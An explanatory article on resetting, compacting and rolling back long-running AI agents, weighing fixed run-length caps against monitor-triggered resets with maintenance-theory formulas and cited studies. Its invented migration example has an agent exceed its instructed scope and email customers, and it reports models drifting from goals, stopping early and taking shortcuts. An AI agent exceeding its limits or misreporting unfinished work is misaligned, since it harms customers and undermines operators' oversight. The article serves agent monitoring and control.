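# Scheduled and monitor-triggered resets and rollback in AI agent deployments

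## What a reset changes, and what can trigger one

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can carry out a task with many steps. Companies use agents to repair software, operate websites and work through business records, and one task can last for hours or days. During that time, an agent can depart from its instructions, the limits its operator set, or the priorities that should guide its work. A deviation is a departure that persists until something corrects it.

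An operator can correct a deviation by resetting the agent, which means clearing the text it has been working from and starting it again from its instructions. Operators can do this on a schedule, after a fixed amount of running, or when a monitor detects a problem. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and has run hundreds of agents on one codebase for weeks, leans towards scheduled resets. Its engineers write that they still need "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". The controller in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) relies on a monitor instead. A second model evaluates a coding agent's work step by step, and the controller aborts the attempt when that model predicts failure.

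### How an agent runs

The model only turns text into more text, and the harness does everything else. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that executes between model calls. The harness assembles the model's input text, called its context, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and can stop or restart the process.

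*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, a few facts about the computer (such as the current directory) and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools. A step is one model call and the action it leads to, and a run is a continuous series of steps.

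Codex sends the whole history again with every call, and the model retains nothing of the task between calls. A reset can work because replacing the context replaces all the information the model has to work with, except what it can read back from files. Contexts also grow because the history is resent each time. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that one call can use. Bolin notes that a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls and exhaust this window.

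Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write the loop as three updates. Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the environment, which for a coding agent is mostly its files. Then:

$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathcal{T}(s_t, u_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})$$

The model $\pi$ produces a decision $u_t$ from the context $c_t$ alone. The decision changes the environment, which returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, such as a command's output. The harness then adds the decision and the observation to the context. An error can therefore be present in both the context and the environment. For example, a misread instruction in $c_t$ can lead to a bad action that alters files in the environment's state $s_{t+1}$, and the altered files enter the context the next time the agent reads them. Removing the error completely requires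 both clearing the misreading from the context and repairing the files.

Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's state more finely, into four stores: the working context, the session history, persistent memory and the environment. The session history is the full transcript, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a transcript as an append-only log that lets a harness fetch any stretch of past events, so a record of the run can outlast the context. Persistent memory holds what the agent itself has recorded for later use. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, documents a feature that lets Claude write files that persist from one session to the next.

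### Compaction, reset, clean restart and rollback

People who build agents use "reset", "restart" and "rewind" loosely, and the words can hide large differences in what an intervention restores.

Compaction is the mildest kind of reset. To save space, the harness replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary, and the same run continues. Codex compacts automatically once the number of tokens passes a threshold. An early version asked the model for a summary and used that as the new input, while the current version replaces the old list of items with a shorter one from OpenAI's servers. Compaction can make a deviation worse. Anthropic's guide for developers warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. A summary can also preserve a mistake, since a model that has misread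 the scope of its task may write the misreading down as settled fact.

A reset replaces the context with a fresh one and leaves the files unchanged. In the notation above, the agent continues from $(c_0, s_t)$, a starting context and a half-finished job, usually with some help such as a handoff note. In a post about long coding projects, Anthropic describes a context reset as clearing the window entirely and starting a fresh agent, with a structured handoff that carries over the previous agent's state and the next steps. The handoff has to contain enough for the new agent to pick up the work cleanly, and Anthropic lists the other drawbacks as a more complicated harness, extra tokens and delay. A reset with a long handoff note is similar to a drastic compaction, but the new context includes only what a person or model chose to put in the note from the old conversation.

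A clean restart also returns the files to their state at the start of the task, $(c_0, s_0)$, which discards all the work done so far. Zhuang and colleagues use a similar reset as one of their comparison strategies. It returns the environment to its initial state but, unlike a strictly clean restart, includes the experiences of earlier attempts in the new attempt's context.

Rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through the run. If the copy covers both context and files, the agent resumes from $(c_k, s_k)$ for some earlier step $k$. Zhuang and colleagues save such a pair at every model call, and after restoring one they add a short memory of the abandoned attempt, such as hypotheses that turned out false. Other software, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, lets the user restore the conversation, the code or both. If the user restores only the code, a deviation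 remains in the context and can lead the agent to spoil the files again. Restoring only the conversation leaves the files as the deviation altered them.

A rollback restores only what the checkpoint saved, which is often less than a user would guess. Rewinding in Claude Code undoes edits the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made to files through shell commands. Zhuang and colleagues restore everything in the agent's working directory and nothing outside it. Inspect is the software the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses to test models. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, an Inspect checkpoint contains the agent's state, chosen directories and the history of events, but no running processes or external side effects.

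| Intervention | Context | Files | Notes the agent wrote | Outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Summary in place of earlier parts | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Reset | Fresh, often with a handoff note | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Clean restart | Fresh | As at the start of the task | Gone, if they were among the restored files | Unchanged |
| Rollback of context and files | As at the checkpoint | As at the checkpoint | As at the checkpoint, if they were among the restored files | Unchanged |

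An outside effect is a change the agent has made beyond its context and restorable files, such as by sending an email or making a payment. None of the four interventions changes it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives a sent email as a case for compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The sender can follow up with a correction, but both messages stay in the recipient's inbox.

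### A run-length cap and a monitor's alarm

A run-length cap is a fixed number of steps, tokens or minutes after which the harness resets the agent, whatever its condition. It requires only a counter in the harness, so nobody has to define a deviation in advance or monitor what the agent is doing.

Limits of this kind are common in agent software, although many of them only stop the agent. UK AISI's guide to Inspect shows a task limited to ten minutes of working time, with a backstop of thirty minutes of elapsed time. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, a run that reaches its maximum number of turns ends with an error result, and the developer's own code has to handle what happens next. Anthropic's example is a small job, fixing some failing tests, that takes four turns: the agent runs the tests, reads the code, edits it and reruns the tests, then reports. A maximum of two turns would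 stop the agent after it had read the code but before it had changed anything. A cap on a longer job also applies regardless of the state of the work, so a harness that resets on a cap needs a way to carry over unfinished work.

Inspect can save a checkpoint after a set number of turns, minutes or tokens. It waits for the current turn to finish before saving, and the agent then continues with its context intact. A checkpoint schedule therefore differs from a cap, although the settings look similar.

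A monitor is a program, model or person that watches an agent's actions, their results and sometimes the model's written reasoning, and raises an alarm when a deviation appears to have occurred. It can raise a false alarm when there is no deviation, or miss a real one. The definition of a false alarm depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* predicts whether a coding attempt will fail, so a false alarm there means aborting a run that would have succeeded. By that definition, stopping an agent that broke a rule but would still have completed its task would count as a false alarm.

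The agent can also act as its own monitor. In AgentRewind, the model judges when it is unlikely to get any further and picks the checkpoint to return to. That seems reasonable for an agent stuck on a failing test, since the failure shows up in its context. It is less suited to an agent that has misunderstood its limits, because the agent bases its judgment on the same context that contains the misunderstanding.

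A monitor alarm or an expired time cap can trigger a reset, which may be a clean restart or a rollback. An alarm usually comes with some evidence to help the operator choose, such as a suspicious action at a certain step, from which they can work backwards. An expired cap gives the operator no reason to prefer one checkpoint over another, because it shows only that the time is up.

### An invented example: migrating customer records

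Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a job that takes 2,000 steps. The company tells the agent not to touch archived records. The agent's restorable files include both databases and a file of progress notes, and the harness saves a checkpoint of context and files every 50 steps.

The agent works correctly for the first 909 steps. At step 910, it starts to treat archived records as in scope. At step 940, it writes this assumption into its progress notes. At step 960, it emails the customers in those records, and at step 970, a monitor raises an alarm.

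The onset of the deviation is step 910, though nobody knows this at the time. The detection delay, the number of steps between onset and alarm, is 60. If the company had used a cap of 100 steps instead, the first reset after the onset would have come at step 1,000, 90 steps into the deviation. Whether a cap or a monitor stops the deviation sooner depends on when the onset falls. With an onset at step 995, the cap would have stopped the deviation after five steps, while a monitor with the same 60-step delay would have raised its alarm at step 1,055.

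This comparison assumes that the deviation would have begun at the same step under either rule, which may not be true. The cap would have given the agent a fresh context at step 900. Whether that makes an onset at step 910 less likely depends on how the hazard, the chance that a deviation begins at the next step, changes as a run gets longer. Maintenance engineers ask how a machine's hazard changes with use before they decide to replace parts on a schedule.

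Suppose also that the monitor had raised an alarm at step 600, when nothing was wrong. A reset then would have discarded a sound context for no benefit. The cap would have done this nine times by step 900. Those resets are not false alarms, because a cap does not judge whether anything is wrong, but each one discards as much context as a false alarm would.

The lost progress depends on what the operator does at step 970. A clean restart discards all 970 steps. A rollback to the checkpoint at step 900 discards 70, of which nine were sound. A rollback to the checkpoint at step 950 would discard only 20, but the harness saved that checkpoint after the onset, so it would restore a context that already includes archived records and a notes file with the same error. After a crash, the latest checkpoint is normally the right one, and Inspect resumes from it.

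A plain reset at step 970 may fail because it discards no files. The new context starts from the correct instructions, but the agent then reads its progress notes to find its place, and the notes list archived records as part of the job. The cap's reset at step 1,000 would have kept the same notes. Rolling back to step 900 removes those notes and restores the archived records, which a reset would have left half migrated.

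The email stays sent whichever of these the operator chooses. An alarm at step 955, only 15 steps sooner, would have stopped it.

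## Resets at a fixed run length

In the migration example, a cap of 100 steps would have reset the agent nine times before anything went wrong. To justify those resets, an operator has to believe either that the agent becomes more likely to deviate the longer it runs or that a deviation can go unnoticed for a long time. The operator also has to believe that a fresh context removes whatever caused the deviation, and that resetting does less harm than it prevents.

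Describing agents as "drifting" suggests that they wear out, so that risk grows the longer they run. Maintenance theory shows that wear justifies fewer scheduled resets than one might expect, and that undetected deviations justify more.

### Age replacement

The mechanical counterpart of a cap is age replacement. An engineer replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches a set age $T$, whichever comes first. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan gave the subject much of its mathematics in 1965. *Testing Exponentiality Against a Trend Change in Mean Time to Failure* (2018) credits them with a standard measure of such a policy, the mean time until a part fails in service. The cost of the policy, as *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) states it, is a ratio:

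$$C(T) = \frac{c_p\,R(T) + c_f\,[1 - R(T)]}{\int_0^T R(t)\,dt}$$

Here $c_p$ is the cost of a planned replacement, $c_f$ the higher cost of replacing a part after it has failed, and $R(T)$ the probability that a part survives to age $T$. The numerator is the expected cost of replacing one part and the denominator is the part's expected time in service, so $C(T)$ is the long-run cost per unit of running time. The best replacement age is the $T$ that minimizes $C(T)$.

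Now suppose the hazard is constant, with the same small probability $h$ of failure at every step. Then $R(t) = e^{-ht}$, and the ratio simplifies to

$$C(T) = h c_f + \frac{h c_p}{e^{hT} - 1}$$

The first term does not depend on $T$. The second is always positive and shrinks as $T$ grows, so the lowest-cost policy is never to replace a working part. With $h = 0.001$, $c_p = 10$ and $c_f = 50$, waiting for failures costs 0.05 per step, while replacing every 100 steps raises the cost to about 0.145. Under a constant hazard, an old part that still works is as good as a new one. Replacing it early does not delay the next failure, since the mean time to failure in service is $1/h$ at any replacement age. The answer changes if the hazard rises with age, and if it rises without limit, there is always one best replacement age.

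Some agent failures, such as crashes, are easy to see. The harness can restart a crashed run immediately, so a cap on run length helps only if crashes become more likely as the run goes on.

Few aircraft parts have a hazard that rises with age. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published the evidence in a 1978 report sponsored by the US Department of Defense, and Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* sets out their figures. United's analysts plotted the hazard of each type of item against its age. About 89% of the items had no wear-out zone, so an age limit could not improve them. Another 5% became gradually more likely to fail but had no clear age at which to act, and only 6% showed pronounced wear-out. Overhauls could even do harm, because a newly reassembled machine is again prone to early failures.

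These percentages count types of item at one airline, so they are not odds for an AI agent. Still, they are a reason to place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that agents wear out. An operator who caps run length because agents get worse with time is claiming that their failure rate rises as they run, and can check whether it does.

### Software that ages

A program can degrade as it runs. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. They described using the method in an AT&T system that collected billing data. A server would restart when it was least busy, and a long computation would restart from an earlier checkpoint.

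Guo, Wu and colleagues (2015) give an example of such aging in *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications*. They plotted fifteen days of processor and memory use by a program that monitors hundreds of sensors at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory. Both rose steadily even though the workload was constant, and the program stops working properly once either gets too high. Here the hazard does grow with running time, and a restart removes the cause.

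The model also includes a risk similar to that of an agent's handoff. During each restart, tasks move across a network to a backup processor and later move back, and either transfer can fail. Restarting too often therefore makes the system less reliable. The best interval depends on how fast the program ages and how risky the transfers are, but not on how long the system has to run.

Scheduled restarts may not help even when a program ages. In Huang and colleagues' model, a program passes from a robust state into a weakened one, from which it may fail. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi generalised that model in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* and found that, if the failure rate in the weakened state is constant, the operator should restart the program the moment it weakens or not at all. Their model also measures the delay before a restart from when the program weakens,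 and assumes the operator can observe that change, but an operator gets no such signal from an agent that has quietly widened its own scope.

### Deviations that nobody sees

Nowlan and Heap still saw a use for schedules. One of their four types of scheduled task is an inspection for failures the crew hasn't noticed. A standby generator is a typical case, since it can break months before anyone needs it.

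An agent's deviation is often hidden in the same way. The agent that began to treat archived records as in scope went on reading, copying and writing records much as before. The argument against early replacement assumed that the old part was known to still work, so it doesn't apply when a deviation is hidden. If the probability of an onset is 0.001 at every step, an agent that has run unchecked for 500 steps has a 39% chance of having already deviated. If the reset works, a fresh context has no chance of having deviated, so it is worth more than the old one even though the hazard is constant.

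The best cap follows from a short calculation. Let $h$ be the probability of an onset at each step, $d$ the cost of each step the agent takes while it is deviating, and $r$ the cost of a reset, with both costs in steps of ordinary work. The harness resets the agent every $T$ steps. The chance of an onset within one stretch of $T$ steps is about $hT$, as long as that number is small. An onset is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the stretch, so the deviation lasts $T/2$ steps on average before the reset ends it. The expected damage in one stretch is $hT \times T/2 \times d$, and the reset adds $r$. Dividing by $T$ gives the loss per step:

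$$L(T) \approx \frac{dhT}{2} + \frac{r}{T}, \qquad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{hd}}$$

Longer stretches mean more damage and fewer resets. The sum is smallest where the two terms are equal, which gives the formula for $T^{*}$.

Inspection engineers have used this square-root rule for decades. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, defined the best schedule as the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failure. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same interval from the cost of one check, the hazard and the loss per unit of undetected failure. For hazards that vary, it makes the frequency of checks proportional to the square root of the hazard, so a phase of work four times as risky would be checked twice as often. A cap resets the agent without inspecting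 it, so $r$ has to include the cost of a whole reset, whereas the engineers' figure includes only the cost of a check.

Suppose $h = 0.001$, $d = 2$ and $r = 10$. Deviation then starts once in a thousand steps on average. Each deviating step loses two steps of work, the step itself and one more to undo it, and each reset takes ten steps of rereading files and finding the place again. The best cap is $\sqrt{20/0.002} = 100$ steps. Damage and resets each account for 0.10 steps of lost work per step run, for a total of 0.20. That is a heavy overhead, but without resets, an agent on a 2,000-step job would on average spend more than half its steps deviating and lose about 1.14 steps of work per step run.

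The inputs are guesses, but the result is not very sensitive to them. A cap of 50 or 200 steps would lose 0.25 per step instead of the 0.20 lost at 100. If the true hazard were four times the assumed one, the best cap would be 50 steps, and staying at 100 would lose 25% more than necessary. An operator can estimate $h$ roughly by auditing a sample of finished runs. Short jobs need no cap, because with these numbers one reset halfway through a job reduces the total loss only if the job is longer than about 141 steps.

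The square-root rule becomes unreliable when each reset loses a lot of work. *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005) gives the example of a machine that earns $1,000 a day while it works and has a constant hazard of 0.01 per day. If an inspection costs $100, the best interval is 4.66 days, and the rule gives nearly the same answer. If an inspection costs $90,000, the best interval is about 468 days, but the rule gives about 138. If a reset sets the agent back by more than $d/h$, or 2,000 steps of work in the example, no cap on run length is worthwhile.

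The formula also assumes that harm builds up with each deviating step, as when an agent migrates the wrong records one at a time. The assumption fails if the agent does all its damage at onset, for example by sending a single email, because ending the deviation sooner would not reduce the harm.

### Does an agent's risk grow as it runs?

Because deviations can stay hidden, a cap on run length can be worthwhile even if the hazard $h$ never rises during a run. Evidence about agents still matters for judging how large $h$ is, what drives it, and whether deviations persist as the formula assumes.

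Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. They placed models in a simulated investment firm and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each turn was a trading quarter in which the agent received new prices and could buy and sell. In one setting, emails and news articles nudged the agent towards a competing goal for 30 quarters. In another, the team instructed the agent to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters and then return to cutting emissions. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. The part that covers active choices compares how much of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal against the amount in an undisturbed baseline run. The team ran every condition with 20 random seeds.

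All four models drifted, but by very different amounts. Under outside pressure, with a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case. When the agent had to switch back after a period of profit-seeking, it drifted more the longer that period had lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens), and only by failing to sell old holdings.

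Arike and colleagues tested whether length itself caused the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking history with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift fell sharply for almost every model and measure. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with meaningless sentences, and drift rose as the number of examples increased. They took this as a sign that models copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, though most of the correlations they based this on were not statistically significant.

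If Arike and colleagues are right, a cap on run length measures the wrong thing, because the risk rises when an agent with a long record of acting one way needs to act another way. A reset at the switch from profit to emissions might have helped a great deal, and a reset 20 quarters earlier hardly at all. This is an inference, since they did not test resets. A reset also would not have sold the unwanted shares, which were in the environment rather than the context. The models date from 2024, and they advise against using their tests to compare later ones, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored too well for the tests to measure much.

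Drift may also stop growing by itself. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) followed three open-weight models through short conversations. In one task, the models had to write text in a fixed format while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with it. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal to keep to. At every turn, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for its next words and those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a speaker that keeps to the goal. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. It fluctuated around a level that differed from model to model, rather than continuing to climb.

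To estimate that level, they related each turn's change in divergence, $\Delta D_t$, to the divergence at that turn:

$$\Delta D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t, \qquad \hat{D}^{*} = -\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative $b$ means that high divergence tends to fall back, and $\hat{D}^{*}$ is the level at which the average change is zero. The slope alone is weak evidence, because measurement noise between turns would also make $b$ negative. The flat trajectories are stronger evidence. Reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered $\hat{D}^{*}$ for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, although drift resumed afterwards in some models.

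Both findings weaken the case for a cap where they apply. If deviations in the worked example corrected themselves after ten steps on average, an agent with no cap would lose only 0.02 per step, compared with 0.10 from resets alone under a 100-step cap. Where a reminder works, it adds only a sentence or two and discards nothing. However, Dongre and colleagues studied exchanges of about ten turns, and differing from GPT-4.1's wording is very different from breaking a limit. An agent that has misread its scope has nothing in its context to correct the mistake, and each record it processes adds another example of the wrong behaviour.

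### What a reset removes, and what it costs

The formula assumes that every reset ends the deviation. If a reset works only half the time, with each attempt independent of the last, a deviation lasts three times as long on average. In the worked example, the best cap then falls to about 58 steps, and the loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.35. Even this assumption is optimistic. If the agent reads its error back from its own notes, it will do so after every reset, and shortening the cap will not end the deviation.

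A fresh start can also introduce a deviation. Suppose that one new context in twenty misreads its handoff note. That error lasts until the next reset, so it adds 0.10 to the loss per step at any cap $T$ and raises the total in the example to about 0.30. A better note can reduce this loss.

Microsoft's limits on Bing Chat show that a reset can cause little disruption when the work is short. Soon after launching the chatbot in early 2023, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make it repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reported. The company then capped sessions at five turns and had users clear the context before starting a new topic. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, so the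 cap did not interrupt most users' work.

Some users complained about Microsoft's cap on Bing chat sessions. Microsoft's follow-up, *the new bing and edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, attributed the cap to "a handful of cases" of the kind that internal testing would not typically find, and acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, and to 20 by the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). It had started with a very short cap when it knew little about the hazard, then lengthened it as the drawbacks for users became clear. The final limit was higher than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first found problems, so either the model had improved or the first cap had been stricter than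 necessary.

A fixed cap disrupts an agent on a 2,000-step job more than it disrupts a Bing user, because the agent reaches every cap but the last with its work unfinished. Compaction on a fixed schedule has the same problem. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises harnesses that compact after a set number of turns or tokens, since they often summarise in the middle of a subgoal and erase information the model still needs. Waiting instead until the context is nearly full lets stale and mistaken text influence the model for many steps. A harness can let the agent finish its current subtask before resetting, which slightly lengthens the run between resets. This usually does little harm, because the loss changes little near the best cap.

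### A cap fits one model

Cursor's fresh starts are the best-known current use of scheduled resets. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes planner agents that create tasks and worker agents that carry them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next iteration starts fresh. Agents organized this way worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin credits the arrangement with preventing tunnel vision in single agents, but also writes that agents occasionally run for far too long. He gives no reset interval and no comparison with runs that lacked fresh starts, so his account is evidence that experienced engineers find them useful, but it does not show how much they help.

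Anthropic's experience is more informative because its engineers first needed resets and then removed them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this because the same agent continued without a fresh context. Resets did, and they became essential to the company's harness for building applications. This is the clearest case of wear-out in an agent, since the hazard rose at a predictable point, near the limit, and a reset before that point removed the cause.

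The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, had largely lost the habit, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that the resets "had become dead weight". With Opus 4.6, its engineers also stopped dividing the work into sprints of one feature each, and ran the separate evaluator once at the end instead of in every sprint.

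In the formula, $h$ had fallen but the cap had not changed. If the hazard in the worked example fell a hundredfold, to 0.00001, the best cap would be 1,000 steps and the loss 0.02 per step. An operator who kept the old cap of 100 would lose about 0.10 per step, five times as much, nearly all of it from resets that prevent nothing. A cap relies on an assumption about the model it was set for, and no error message appears when that assumption becomes outdated.

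The harness and the task matter too. Lin found that Opus 4.5 "tends to stop earlier and take shortcuts when convenient", and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much better at long autonomous work and at avoiding drift. Anthropic used the same Opus model in a different harness and found that early stopping largely disappeared. Both accounts can be right, since a model may stop early for reasons unrelated to its context limit, which resets would not fix. Anthropic's result also concerns unfinished work, so it does not show that Opus 4.5 would keep to a limit on archived records for 2,000 steps.

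Work from 2026 has moved further towards compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as a routine part of long runs and says harnesses trigger it well before the context is full because models perform worse as contexts grow. Developers have also begun to train models for it. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air jointly on doing tasks and writing its own summaries. Its score rose by 6.6 points, to 66.4%, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and by 4.9 points, to 26.2%, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The baseline was the same model using compaction without this training, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at coding. Still, such training can change how much an interruption sets a run back, in which case $r$, like $h$, depends on the model.

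Anthropic looked for unnecessary harness components by removing one at a time and reviewing the effect on the finished application. An operator can test a run-length cap the same way whenever the model changes. If the cap is meant to stop hidden deviations, the operator also has to audit runs with and without it for limits the agents broke, because an agent can break a limit and still deliver working software.

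## Resets triggered by a monitor

With a monitor, the harness resets the agent only when a measurement suggests something is wrong, instead of relying on an assumed safe run length. Engineers made the same change with machines. In condition-based maintenance, they service a machine when measurements show that it is deteriorating, instead of at fixed ages. This works when a fault gives an early sign and leaves time to act. An agent that drifts slowly often gives such a sign, but one that issues a single destructive command may give none beforehand, and a reset afterwards comes too late to prevent the damage.

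### The interval between a sign and a failure

A worn bearing vibrates before it seizes. Engineers use P, for potential failure, to mean the point when a fault can first be detected, and F, for functional failure, to mean the point when the machine stops doing its job. The time between them, called the P-F interval, determines how often to check the machine. If a bearing always vibrates for six weeks before seizing, checking every four weeks will catch every case at least two weeks before the bearing seizes, while checking every twelve weeks will miss half of them.

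The operational researcher A. H. Christer developed this idea into the delay-time model, which adds a defective state to the working and failed states used in age replacement. *A review on maintenance optimization*, by de Jonge and Scarf, defines the delay time as the time from when a defect first becomes identifiable until the failure. This is different from an agent monitor's detection delay.

Suppose an inspector checks every $\tau$ steps and always finds a defect that is there. A defect with delay time $h$ escapes if it appears more than $h$ steps before the next check. If defects are equally likely to appear at any point between checks, the chance of that is $(\tau - h)/\tau$, or zero when $h$ is longer than $\tau$. Averaging over all delay times, with $f(h)$ as their probability density, gives the share of defects that become failures:

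$$b(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} \frac{\tau - h}{\tau}\, f(h)\, dh$$

In the migration example, the deviation began at step 910 and the agent emailed the customers at step 960. If the email counts as the failure and the error was visible from the start, the delay time was 50 steps. A monitor that read the transcript every 100 steps would have had a 50% chance of preventing the email, and one that read it every 50 steps would certainly have prevented it.

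In practice, the delay between sign and harm varies, and a short delay can end before the next check. If delays average 50 steps but follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few long ones, checking every 50 steps misses 37% of deviations, and checking every 10 steps still misses 9%. An operator who knows only the average delay will therefore check too rarely.

The delay also depends on what the monitor reads, and choosing a better signal can gain as much time as checking more often. A monitor that read only the agent's progress notes would have detected nothing until step 940, leaving 20 steps instead of 50.

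### Acting at a threshold

When deterioration is a matter of degree, like the length of a crack, engineers use a control limit, which means they act when the measured deterioration passes a threshold. *On the mathematical condition-based maintenance modelling for continuously deteriorating systems* (Bérenguer, 2008) includes the control limit among the decision rules for such systems and models the deterioration as a gamma process, which rises by random amounts and never falls.

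The threshold has to lie below the harmful level, because deterioration continues until the next check. If $L$ is the harmful level, $g$ the fastest plausible growth per unit of time and $\tau$ the time between checks, the highest safe limit is

$$M = L - g\tau$$

Suppose an agent manages a portfolio and has instructions to cut the portfolio's carbon emissions. Its operator considers it harmful to have 20% of the budget in the wrong companies. This share can grow by up to three percentage points a quarter, and a monitor measures it once a year. The limit that triggers a reset then has to be 8%. If the share usually grows by only one point a quarter, most resets will come long before they are necessary. Measuring every quarter would raise the limit to 17%.

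Agents may violate two assumptions behind this calculation. Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen (2007) consider the proper models of deterioration to be processes with independent increments, in which future growth does not depend on past growth. But Arike and colleagues' trading agents seemed to copy the pattern of behaviour in their context. If so, each purchase that goes against the goal makes the next one more likely, and an operator who estimates $g$ from the early part of a run will set the limit too high.

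Deterioration in a gamma process also never reverses, while the divergence that Dongre and colleagues measured in short conversations fluctuated around a steady level. A threshold within that normal range would repeatedly reset a healthy agent.

### A detector and a scheduler on Android phones

Android phones slow down over time because system processes accumulate data they no longer need. In *Software Micro-Rejuvenation for Android Mobile Systems* (2021), Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues built a monitor that copes with noisy measurements of running software. It combines a detector for this aging with a scheduler that decides what to do about it.

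After each reboot or cleanup, the detector records how the healthy phone behaves. It then tracks several indicators, including how long apps take to open and how much memory the central system process uses. It tests recent samples of each indicator for a trend at 95% confidence, and counts a trend as an alert only if it persists for a set period. The detector raises an alarm only for certain combinations of alerts, such as slower launches together with growing memory use, so a single alert does not trigger a cleanup. Each alarm includes a confidence level and an estimate of the time left before the phone becomes too slow.

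The scheduler chooses an action based on that information, how busy the phone is, and a policy set by the user. It can warn the user, clean up immediately, or wait until closer to the expected failure. The cleanup clears selected data containers and requires no restart. To find suitable containers, Cotroneo and colleagues searched the central system process for stored data that the phone could regenerate, such as cached images and lists of nearby WiFi networks, and narrowed 12,674 containers down to 36 candidates.

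They tested the design on one phone model in five six-hour runs under heavy simulated use. With no remedy, launch times for seven app screens grew by 54 to 238 milliseconds. Cleaning up three system services reduced that growth by 62% on average, and periodically rebooting the phone reduced it by 75%, but each reboot can make the phone unusable for minutes.

The two treatments differed in both timing and how much they cleared, so this comparison doesn't show how much the detector itself helped. To separate the two effects, Cotroneo and colleagues would have needed to run the same small cleanup on a fixed schedule or trigger full reboots with the detector. They also ran each condition only once.

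The design would still transfer well to an agent harness. Because detection is separate from scheduling, an operator can replace the monitor without changing the reset code, and the scheduler can let an agent finish a subtask before resetting it. The healthy baseline transfers less well, because a phone is healthy after a reboot but an agent may misread its handoff note and start with an error. A detector that used the agent's first steps as the baseline would then treat that error as normal. It is safer to compare the agent's behavior with the operator's instructions.

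### What the advantage depends on

Measuring a machine's condition is not always worth the effort. In *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance*, De Jonge, Teunter and Tinga (2017) numerically compared condition-based maintenance with maintenance at fixed times, because earlier comparisons had relied on a few examples. They found that the relative performance of condition-based maintenance depends strongly on how the machine deteriorates, how severe failures are, how long maintenance takes to set up, how accurate the measurements are, and how much the level of deterioration at which a machine fails varies.

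Some of these factors favour monitoring an agent. It is hard to predict from the length of a run when an agent will start to deviate, so measurement adds more than it does for machines that all wear at the same rate, whose condition can be judged by their age. Setup time is also short, because a harness can reset an agent in seconds, while a factory may wait weeks for a part and a crew.

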